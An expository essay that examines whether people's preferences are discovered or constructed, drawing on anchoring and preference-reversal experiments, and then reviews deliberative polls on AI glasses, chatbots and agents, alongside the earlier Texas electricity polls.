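The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic helped develop the view that preferences are constructed. On this view, people asked about something unfamiliar often build an answer on the spot from whatever is at hand, such as the first number they see. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there.

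The economist Charles Plott put forward the discovered view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott holds that everyone has coherent preferences, but that their decisions don't always reveal them. In his account, biases can sway someone facing an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and enough at stake, the person makes considered choices that reflect their stable preferences.

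On both views, a person's first answers can be erratic and may well settle with repetition. The views differ on where the answers settle. Suppose a researcher randomly splits people into two groups, shows each group a different irrelevant number, and then asks everyone the same question many times.

| | If people discover preferences | If people construct them |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | May differ between the groups | Differ between the groups |
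| Each person's later answers | Become consistent | Become consistent with their first answer |
| Gap between the groups after practice | Closes | Can last |
| Choosing and pricing the same things | Give the same ranking in the end | Can go on giving different rankings |

A researcher therefore can't settle the question by watching one person become consistent. They have to compare people who had different starting points, or compare different ways of asking.

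### Rankings that reverse

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared two ways of asking people about their preferences between bets. Participants chose between pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one offering a very good chance of a small prize and the other a modest chance of a large one, and they also priced each bet separately. For example, the safer bet might win $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise lose $1, while the long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both pay about $3.85 on average. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

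This is called a preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. An observer who saw only the prices would infer the opposite ranking from an observer who saw only the choices. In 1979, Plott and David Grether tried to make the effect disappear by using real money and ruling out other explanations economists might offer, but the reversals persisted.

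A ranking can also depend on whether people see the options together. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately were more favourable to the first, while those who compared them side by side preferred the second, presumably because 5,000 jobs is hard to judge without another figure to compare it with. A customer who reads that a shopping agent makes one wrong purchase in 300 may have the same difficulty.

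### An arbitrary first price

In their first experiment, Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that the overall level of the answers is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

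The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so the next experiment used something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. The 132 participants heard 30 seconds of it, and then some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise, and did this nine times. Each time, a computer drew a random price. If that price was higher than the participant's, the participant heard the noise and received the computer's price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

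Participants who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although the discovered view would lead us to expect it to. However, nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice.

Another experiment used noises ten times as long, with payments raised to match. Some of the 90 participants priced the noises from shortest to longest, and others from longest to shortest. The experiment also showed how an early answer constrains later ones.

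| Noise | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

People who started with the short noise had little idea what to charge for it, but they knew that a longer one should cost more, so they adjusted upwards from their first price. Those who started with the long noise adjusted downwards. Each person's prices look sensible, but the two groups' prices for the same ten minutes of noise differ by almost $2.

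Ariely and colleagues then let 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Bids moved closer together within each group, but bids in groups that had first been asked about 10 cents stayed far below those in groups first asked about $1. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. Someone who observed only one group could easily have mistaken the price it settled on for what the noise was worth to people.

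Some preferences did survive the manipulation. The starting number made no detectable difference to how participants ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk. But they had no exchange rate between the noise and money. The problem isn't limited to money. A similar manipulation doubled how long people would listen to the noise to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, from 82 seconds to 162. Likewise, a customer may be sure that an agent should ask before buying a sofa and needn't ask before buying milk, without having a spending limit in mind.

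### How well the result holds up

Later researchers have had mixed success repeating these experiments. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used similar products but had participants generate the starting number on a computer. The correlation between this number and selling prices ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for buying prices in the original study. They found no clear effect on buying prices either, and none on valuations of lotteries.

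Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tried to find out why in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. They varied whether the number came from a social security number or a shuffled deck of cards, and whether the students took part in class or in a laboratory. Neither mattered much. Among their 116 students, each extra dollar in the starting number raised the average offer by about 19 cents, an effect between those found in the two earlier studies.

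In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof had 316 students roll a ten-sided die in front of the experimenter to set a price for a bottle of wine. Students who rolled high numbers then wanted €6.07 for the wine, and those who rolled low numbers wanted €5.79. An extra euro on the die raised the price they wanted by about 2 cents, which is not statistically significant.

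Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments that used real payments. They found no effect where participants could plainly see that the number was random, and a substantial one where the number was informative or might have seemed so. They put Yoon and colleagues' cards in the second category because the instructions hadn't ruled out a link between the number on the card and the product's price. Within that category, the effect was stronger for unfamiliar goods. But very few studies made the randomness plain, and the only unfamiliar goods in those studies were lotteries. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much broader analysis of 2,601 results, also finds a large effect overall but reduced or absent effects with random numbers or incentives.

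Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and considered the result a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. Ioannidis and colleagues report that the higher starting number raised prices by 29% in the replication. In the original, the group that considered 50 cents asked for about 50% more than the group that considered 10 cents.

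So an obviously random number probably has little effect on what people will pay, while a number that looks like a hint has a considerable effect. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that people are too easily persuaded that a number is informative, which is a different failing from having no preferences. This fits the wine and keyboard results well, but it fits the noise results less well, because people can't learn from a hint how much they dislike a noise they have just heard. Ariely and colleagues also showed people 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. They found that the first number influenced the last price more than the most recent number did. If people had been treating the numbers as information, the order should not have mattered.

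For a new AI product, both explanations lead to the same practical problem. A suggested monthly limit of $500 on a shopping agent looks like advice from people who know the product, and the customer has little experience to judge it by. Starting numbers have had the most influence under these conditions.

### What practice changes

The best evidence for the discovered view comes from the economist John List's work at trading-card shows. In a study published in 2003, he gave people one of two collectibles at random and then offered to swap it for the other. If they knew which one they preferred, about half should have accepted. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. The dealers may have been people who never got attached to their possessions, but List also found evidence that trading experience itself reduced reluctance to swap.

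This shows that practice can remove the influence of an irrelevant fact, in this case which object a person happened to receive. It is less clear whether the dealers had discovered what the objects meant to them. A dealer mainly needs to know what other people will pay, and can learn that without finding out what it is like to keep the object.

Sugden and several colleagues tested the discovered view directly around 2000 and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of choice even after practising on repeated tasks with real incentives, sometimes in markets. When practice does bring people's answers closer together, they may be copying each other. In the wine experiment by Ioannidis and colleagues, students traded with each other after stating their first price. Afterwards, their prices were on average €1.64 away from their group's original average, down from €2.06. The students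 may have been conforming, or sensibly using other people's bids to estimate the wine's shop price.

List's dealers had also traded for years and got quick feedback on each trade. So even if the discovered view is right, people may take years to discover their preferences about AI agents.

### Why consistent answers prove little

Ariely and colleagues explain consistency using the example of a shopper who has only a range of prices in mind for wine. She might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, and for whatever reason she agrees. To be consistent, she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25. If she remembers her earlier answers and reasons correctly from them, she will never contradict herself, although her first answer could easily have gone the other way.

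The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose, since they could afford less of it. So this pattern, which economists usually expect from people with stable preferences, doesn't show that such preferences exist.

Surveys can produce the same appearance of order. In one study that Ariely and colleagues cite, people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argue that dollar answers on public issues express attitudes. That would explain the similar amounts, since someone can feel as strongly about one lake as about hundreds. Responses become more sensitive to quantity when the same person values both amounts. For household goods such as toilet paper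 and tuna, the price difference between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as great when one person priced both. A researcher who only asks people to value both amounts may mistake their effort to be consistent for a precise preference.

The observer who watched a customer pick "autonomous" three times became 99.75% sure that the customer valued convenience by treating the choices as three separate pieces of evidence. If the customer made the second and third choices only to match the first, the observer should have stayed at 88%. If an irrelevant feature of the screen determined the first choice, the observer should have stayed at 50%.

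One way to go beyond consistency is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended this idea in emails that Sugden published. In his example, someone arrives at a theatre having lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash, and has to decide whether to buy a ticket. In his informal observations, people who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who considered the cash first kept to their decision to buy. Kahneman took this as a sign that people regarded one answer as more truly their own.

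But he also described cases where the method fails. When people see that they have answered differently depending on whether a policy is described as saving lives or letting people die, even though the outcomes are identical, they are often "dumbfounded" and can't say which answer is right. Sugden doubts that people have a true self that could settle such conflicts. This reaction may be common with a new technology, and it is useful to researchers because it shows that there isn't yet a preference to report.

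People may still lack a preference after trying something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can form a well-founded answer beforehand, however carefully they think. Her examples include having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire.

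Paul distinguishes two ways in which an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them what something is like when nothing else could have done so, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Her argument concerns experiences that do both:

1. To choose rationally by the usual standard, a person gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total.
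2. In many choices about how to live, the value that matters is what it would be like for the person to live through the outcome.
3. A person can assign this value only if they can imagine the outcome well enough.
4. They can't do so before an epistemically transformative experience.
5. They therefore can't assign the values that a rational choice requires.
6. If the experience also changes what they care about, they face a further question, which the usual standard leaves open: should they choose by their present preferences or by the ones they will have afterwards?

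The second premise limits which choices Paul's argument covers. Someone who wants a shopping agent only to save $40 a month can check whether it does, without having to imagine anything. Delegating the groceries is also a small change compared with having a child. The argument fits better when someone is deciding whether to let agents handle most of their daily decisions, or when a young mathematician is deciding whether to build a career around judging proofs that machines produce.

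The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that a person can have good evidence about how much they would value an experience without knowing what it is like. If most parents who resemble me are glad to have had children, that is evidence that I would be too, so the third premise is false. Paul answers that such evidence describes people on average, while the chooser wants to know how they themselves will respond. She also thinks that someone who made such a personal choice purely from statistics would be setting aside their own point of view.

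The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people can make a choice without knowing how they would value its outcome. They can instead assign probabilities to the values it might have for them. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that they would value life with an agent at 8 and a 40% chance that they would value it at 1, its expected value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1, or 5.2. They can then compare this with the value of a life they know.

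Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of revelation. People ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it. They can answer the question about discovery beforehand, because it doesn't depend on how the experience turns out.

None of these replies fully deals with the sixth premise. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and taking a weighted average of the values they assign to each outcome:

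V(outcome) = w₁·U(past) + w₂·U(present) + w₃·U(future)

The weights add up to 1, and each U is how much that self values the outcome. Suppose someone is deciding whether to hand all their food shopping and meal planning to an agent, and they expect to grow to like it if they do.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doing it themselves | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Hand it over | 0 | 2 | 9 |

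If only the present self counts, the person should keep doing the shopping. If only the present and future selves count, handing it over is better whenever the present self has less than about 43% of the weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for past, present and future, keeping the task scores 6.4 and handing it over scores 5.1. Including the past self, who perhaps learned to cook from a grandparent and cared a great deal about it, therefore changes the decision. Pettigrew's formula makes the disagreement clear, but people still have to choose the weights. It also works only if a 9 for one self means as much as a 9 for another, which is hard to check when their standards differ.

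### When there are no witnesses

Testimony is weakest as evidence when nobody has had the experience. People who have had a human assistant for decades can describe something like long life with an AI agent, but someone has to judge how similar the two are. Even later witnesses may be hard to interpret, because they will judge the experience by preferences that it helped to form. A contented vampire, for example, would recommend becoming one, but perhaps only because the change altered what they want. Residents of Stockholm came to view a congestion charge more favorably after living with it, which raises a milder form of the same doubt.

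We can still calculate with probabilities spread over the possible values, but without witnesses those probabilities are little more than guesses. Pettigrew's formula has the same weakness, because its result can depend on a one-point difference in how a future self would value something, and nobody can currently detect that difference in a person who doesn't exist yet. In the example above, suppose the present self has 40% of the weight and the future self 60%. Handing over the shopping then scores 6.2, and keeping it scores 6. If the future self would value the new arrangement at 8 instead of 9, handing it over scores 5.6 and the decision reverses.

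The lack of prior experience weakens revelation least, since people can want to find out what something is like even if no one has tried it, and the first person to try it has the most to find out. But curiosity is a better reason to try something than to commit to it. It can justify using an agent for a month, much as drivers have borrowed electric cars in trials, but it gives little support to a choice that is hard to undo. It also doesn't justify imposing the experience on other people. Someone who wears recording glasses may want to find out what life with them is like, but the friends they record have no such wish.

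Philosophers sometimes turn instead to what a better-informed version of the person would want. If Paul is right, though, no information short of the experience would be enough, and someone who has had it may no longer share the original person's concerns.

### Helping people build a view

If people construct their answers anyway, a researcher can at least help them construct good ones. Payne and colleagues call for a "building code" for this, a set of guidelines that protect against known faults in the way people form preferences. The experiments above suggest what a procedure for a shopping agent's spending limit could look like:

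1. Explain what each setting does, and check that the person has understood it.
2. Ask what they want from the agent and what would annoy them, before any number appears.
3. Let them consider each option alone and then side by side.
4. Ask for a limit, with half of the participants, chosen at random, starting from a low figure and half from a high one.
5. Ask again in another form, for example by having them choose between complete descriptions of how the agent would behave.
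6. Show them where their answers conflict, and let them revise an answer, explain the difference or say that they have no view yet.

The fourth step measures how far the result depends on the question. Suppose that people who first see $100 settle on an average limit of $150, and people who first see $400 settle on $240. Each extra dollar in the starting figure raised the average answer by 30 cents. Reporting only the overall average of $195 would hide this, so it would be more accurate to report both averages, the 30 cents, and the share of people who said they had no view. If the sixth step brings the two averages together, that is some evidence that people had a preference to discover. If the gap remains, the researcher knows how much of the answer came from the survey.

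A defensible view also differs from an accurate forecast. Payne and colleagues note that the right method depends on whether the aim is design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which limit customers will pick should copy the real settings screen, including any suggested figure, because customers will respond to it. To decide which figure to suggest, the company needs the slower procedure, because customers' choices on the real screen partly reflect the figure already there.

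## Deliberative polls on technologies few people have used

A deliberative poll takes a few hundred people through explanations and questions together, while the procedure for setting a spending limit does this with one person at a time. Participants in the poll also argue with each other and question experts before giving a final answer. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method because people often answer ordinary polls on unfamiliar subjects they haven't thought much about. AI companies now use it for products that most of the public has never tried.

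### How the method works

Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, describe eight polls that electric utilities in Texas held between 1996 and 1998. Recent polls on AI follow much the same order, but online:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the population. In Texas, they interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 people by telephone for each poll.
2. They invite these people to a weekend of discussion. Participants in Texas received $150 to $200, plus meals and a hotel room.
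3. Before the event, participants get briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each option. A committee of people with opposing interests vets the text. In Texas the committees included environmentalists, consumer groups and the oil industry, and their members all accepted the text as balanced.
4. Participants discuss the options in small groups. A trained moderator leads each group in person. Online, software manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who haven't spoken.
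5. Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
6. Participants answer the first survey again.
7. A control group, which takes no part in the event, also answers both surveys.

Participants don't have to agree on anything, unlike members of a citizens' jury or a consensus conference.

The control group shows how far opinions would have moved anyway, perhaps because of the news or because people think harder about a question the second time they see it. Researchers subtract this change from the participants' change:

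Effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If opposition to a product rises by 18 points among participants and by 5 among controls, the event accounts for 13.

Fishkin claims that the final survey shows what the public would want if it were better informed and had discussed the issue more. This public is hypothetical, so the survey doesn't predict the next ordinary poll, since most people will never spend a weekend on the subject. It also doesn't predict what people would want after using a product, because the participants may never have used it.

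The claim depends on the participants resembling everyone else, and most people decline the invitation. In Texas, about 8% of the people the pollsters tried to reach attended. Luskin and colleagues compared them with people who took the first survey but stayed at home. The participants knew somewhat more but had similar policy preferences. The two groups differed significantly on 29% of the knowledge questions but only 6% of the policy questions. Chance alone would produce differences on about 5%.

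Meta's forum on chatbots in October 2023 recruited people differently, using the polling firm YouGov's panels, which people had chosen to join (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in the event, and 1,545 took part. The 1,108 people in the control group had also expressed interest, so comparing them with the participants can't show how either group differs from people who would never volunteer. Weighting the results by age, gender and education helps only if volunteers think like non-volunteers in the same demographic groups. That is a bigger assumption for AI than for electricity, because people who dislike technology may be the least willing to spend a weekend discussing it on video calls.

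### The forum on AI glasses

In November 2025, 319 Americans took part in a forum on AI glasses and other wearable AI devices. Meta, which sells such glasses, organised it with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The lab published the results in June 2026. Participants rated three ways of deciding what the glasses record.

| Proposal | All participants, before and after | "Don't know" or no answer | Only those with an answer |
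|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide alone (opposed) | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% | 63.1% → 75.7% |
| The glasses choose but ask first (in favour) | 41.3% → 46.0% | 14.9% → 4.4% | 48.5% → 48.1% |
| The wearer controls recording (in favour) | 72.5% → 85.5% | 10.0% → 1.9% | 80.6% → 87.2% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

Much of the movement came from people who previously had no answer. Opposition to glasses that decide alone rose by 18 points, while "don't know" fell by 9.4, the middle of the scale by 6.4 and support by only 2.2. Individuals may have moved in other directions too, but the forum evidently didn't change many supporters' minds. Support for glasses that ask first seems to have grown by almost five points, but it didn't grow as a share of people who gave an answer.

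This pattern could mean that people discovered preferences they already had, or that they formed them during the weekend. The reasons they gave fit either account. Many participants worried about recording people who hadn't agreed to it and about leaks of their own data. They were more open to automatic recording in an emergency, or for people with disabilities who would otherwise have to give permission constantly. Someone could bring such concerns from other areas of life and still have had no view on glasses before that weekend.

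Participants also rated the same proposals for a world ten years in the future where many people wear AI glasses. After deliberation, 71.2% opposed glasses that decide alone and 82.6% wanted the wearer in control, almost the same as for the present. Support for glasses that ask first was slightly lower, at 40.5%. The Lab concludes that people value control highly in both situations. But participants knew no more about living in that world than about living with the glasses today. They had also just rated the same three proposals, so they may have repeated their answers to be consistent. The stable answers are therefore weak evidence of what people will want in ten years.

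The answers about who should set the rules were more puzzling. After deliberation, 67.9% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, "based on social norms and expectations". Yet 64.5% opposed having no rules, up from 47.9%, and more people opposed than supported letting governments or companies decide. Participants seem to have relied on norms to serve as rules. Norms for phones may carry over to some extent, as several participants expected, but hardly anyone has had to work out how to behave around a friend whose glasses might be recording. Participants had clearer views about places with an obvious authority. The share who wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

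Even after a weekend of discussion, participants found it much harder to judge whether the glasses would be useful to them than to say what rules the glasses should follow. When asked whether the glasses would help them do what they want at work, 17.3% had no answer before the forum and 15.4% had none afterwards. Some of them were probably retired, as 22.8% of participants were 65 or older. On daily life, the share without an answer fell further, from 15.0% to 8.0%, but it was still higher than for any of the proposals about recording.

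The knowledge test points the same way.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The Lab acknowledges that participants learned terms but little about how the systems work. Someone can oppose automatic recording for good reasons without knowing how a model learns. But a person weighing the convenience of the glasses against the risk to their data would presumably benefit from knowing what data such systems use. The Lab adds that firsthand experience with wearables will help people understand what the devices can do.

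A control group answered both surveys, but the Lab's published tables compare it with the participants only before the event. At that point the two groups differed on just two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant set the rules, and neither group liked the idea. This suggests that comparing the groups after the event would have been fair. Without the control group's second answers, readers can't tell how much of the 18-point rise in opposition the forum caused. Re-reading the questions is unlikely to explain a rise that large on its own, but it could explain a change of four or five points.

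### Chatbots and agents

According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the glasses forum was the latest in a Meta series that began with a forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. About 60% of participants in the 2023 forum on chatbots had already used ChatGPT or something similar, so researchers could compare them with people who had only heard about the technology.

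Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly agreed, but that non-users were more cautious. The largest gaps were in the United States. Before deliberation, users there were about 20 percentage points more in favour of humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romantic relationships. After deliberation, the gaps generally narrowed a little as both groups moved towards each other. In Brazil, however, the gap grew over chatbots that may offend users who have been warned, largely because non-users withdrew their support.

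The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and it also rose in the other three countries. Some of the "non-users" had therefore tried one by the time they answered again, so the results don't establish that a good briefing can partly stand in for experience. Chatbots were free and took a minute to open, so curious participants could easily try one. People who discuss AI glasses or a purchasing agent can't test them so easily, and their views may converge less.

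In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey joined a forum on how proactive and personal AI agents should be, with a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another forum on agents, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners alongside Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as needing approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them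 directly rather than guessing from their location or language.

Requiring approval before the final step is sensible, but people may gradually stop reading the approval requests closely, as users of Anthropic's programming agent did. A participant could study a balanced briefing and question several experts without realising how quickly this habit would form. The finding about culture is probably safer to act on, because people already know what it is like when someone guesses their customs wrongly.

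Alice Siu, the Lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of questions about agents.

### A deliberation on a law that changed

People may also have to judge AI systems that others use on them. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked members of the public about rules for algorithms that help make decisions in employment, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes two deliberating groups, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The deliberating groups discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, including consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems.

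A rental applicant may never learn that an algorithm ranked them below others, so even people with plenty of exposure to these systems may have little experience to draw on. A briefing can help a lot, because it tells people about something that may already have happened to them. The Colorado group has only 52 people, so its sampling error is about 14 points in either direction, enough to hide most differences between Colorado and the rest of the country.

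In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a lighter one that focuses on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Seven months after the event, anyone who wanted to use the participants' views had to work out which ones applied to the new law. Views on what a rejected applicant deserves to know would carry over better than views on a particular clause of the old one.

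### What happened after the Texas polls

The Texas polls are old enough to compare with later policy. State regulators required utilities to consider their customers' wishes when planning new power supplies, but most customers had never thought about the subject. Across the eight polls, the average share of participants willing to pay something extra each month for wind or solar power rose from 52% before deliberation to 84% after it.

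That figure made the polls famous, but other answers moved the opposite way. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that more than half of customers arrived wanting their utility to pursue renewable energy first. In many of the polls this share fell after deliberation, sometimes dramatically, while the share who put energy efficiency first rose in all eight. Luskin and colleagues think that participants started with unrealistic ideas of what renewable energy could do at the time and what it would cost. They ended up wanting it as part of a mix, and many realised that a dollar or two a month from everyone would pay for quite a lot of it.

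Lehr and colleagues also found that people's values changed less than their choices between energy sources. We would expect this if participants already knew what they cared about and lacked only facts about how to get it. Cost was the exception, as the importance participants gave to using the cheapest fuel fell by more than a point on a ten-point scale in each of the first three polls. Participants may have learned that cheap fuel has hidden costs, or a weekend among people discussing pollution may have made their own bills seem less important.

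Policy then moved in the direction participants had favoured. In 1999 Texas required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003 companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity. In the four polls that included a question about who should bear the extra cost, most participants wanted all customers to share it, and the plans utilities agreed with regulators tended to spread it that way.

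There is good evidence that the polls influenced at least one important official. Galbraith and Price (2013) report that Pat Wood, the state's chief electricity regulator, attended the first poll in Corpus Christi, a port that serves the petrochemical industry. When he told the participants that the market would serve them well, one man slammed his hand on the podium and complained that officials were going to do nothing. The support for renewable energy surprised Wood so much that he first thought there must be a mistake. But Governor George W. Bush had already told him to "get smart on wind", Texas had strong winds, and the bids for new wind projects were competitive with fossil fuel plants. Lehr and colleagues say that the polls alone didn't produce the law. *Energy Choices* (2010), a one-page summary by the Center for Deliberative Democracy, links the polls to the state's lead in wind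 power but omits this caution.

One utility, Central Power and Light, went back to its participants more than a year after the first poll. It planned to add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills for a wind farm, so it described the project to them and asked whether the charge was too high. They accepted it and suggested that the company might do more. This suggests that their support lasted after they went home, at least for a small sum. It is weaker evidence about the larger amounts people had named at the events, where the median for renewable energy ranged from $1.50 to $6.50 a month across the utilities. Lehr and colleagues expected real payments to fall short of those figures.

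The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. Texans had used electricity all their lives, and power from a wind farm runs a refrigerator as well as power from coal. They lacked facts about costs and reliability, which a briefing can supply. People can also learn from a briefing what AI glasses do and where the recordings go, but not how they will feel after a year of wearing them or of sitting opposite someone who does.

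### Who sets the questions

AI companies pay for many of these events and help decide what participants discuss. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. In a *WIRED* essay excerpted by The Living Library, someone who had seen the process from the inside called Meta's forums a valuable proof of concept, but argued that a truly democratic version would need to be more transparent and give participants more power.

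Sponsors can influence the result through wording alone. At the glasses forum, all three proposals about recording were worded from the wearer's point of view, with phrases such as "my environment" and "without my involvement". Participants still raised the privacy of bystanders, but the survey included no proposal such as "other people's glasses should need my permission to record me". Someone might want both full control of their own glasses and a veto over everyone else's, but those wishes conflict whenever two people meet.

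Organisers reply that outsiders vet the briefings, that participants write their own questions for the experts, and that the experts disagree. Academics and civil society groups checked the agents forum's materials. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, one of these reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum, so not all of them were outsiders. Results sometimes go against a sponsor's apparent interest. For example, opposition to glasses that record on their own was 72.7%, which would have disappointed a company that wanted approval for them.

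A consistent shift in favour of AI should worry the organisers more. The Lab has published before-and-after figures for ten national groups in Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, and in all ten, more people thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases range from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. People may have learned about uses they hadn't known of, or enjoyed a well-run event on an AI-assisted platform. At the glasses forum, 87% rated the event as valuable, though 20% agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

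The eight Texas polls provide some evidence on how much the content of an event matters. Luskin and colleagues worried most that a charismatic expert might sway participants, but 231 experts appeared across the polls, most of them only once, and opinions still changed in similar ways. Individual speakers therefore probably made little difference, but the topics covered did seem to matter. In the first three polls, which barely mentioned electricity deregulation, support for competition fell, in one case from 0.58 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the five later polls, where briefings and experts addressed deregulation directly, support rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by amounts too small to be significant. The issue had also become more prominent in Texas politics by then, so the briefings may not be the whole explanation. Still, before treating a fall in support as informed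 opposition, a company should check whether the participants discussed the subject at all.

Similar results from repeated events can't rule out a slant in the shared materials, because it would push every group in the same direction. Organisers could test for a slant by writing two versions of the briefing, both acceptable to the committee, and giving each to a random half of the participants. If one version began with people the glasses had helped and the other with people who had been recorded against their will, any lasting gap between the halves would show how much of the result came from the briefing.

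### Confidence, understanding and time

At the glasses forum, "don't know" answers almost disappeared on most policy questions, while knowledge of how AI works improved only a little. Participants may have become sure of their opinions faster than they became well informed. In the Texas polls, participants did better on 23 of 28 factual questions but significantly worse on three. In two of the polls, for example, fewer people knew afterwards which group of customers used the most electricity.

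If learning changed people's minds, those who knew most at the end should have moved furthest in the direction the group moved. Luskin and colleagues tested this for six policies, controlling for each person's starting opinion. The better informed did move further on three, including using a mix of energy sources. Knowledge made no clear difference on two others, including renewable energy. Support for building fossil fuel plants rose overall, but the better informed moved less than everyone else. So knowledge explains some of the changes, while others may owe more to the influence of other people in the room. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers a way to investigate this by matching small-group transcripts to surveys, and by separating a general drift towards the group's average from changes in participants' positions relative to one another.

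The best follow-up comes from a poll on elections, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Researchers surveyed more than 500 Americans again three months after they had deliberated, along with a control group.

| | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights after prison (in favour) | 50% | 65% | 58% |
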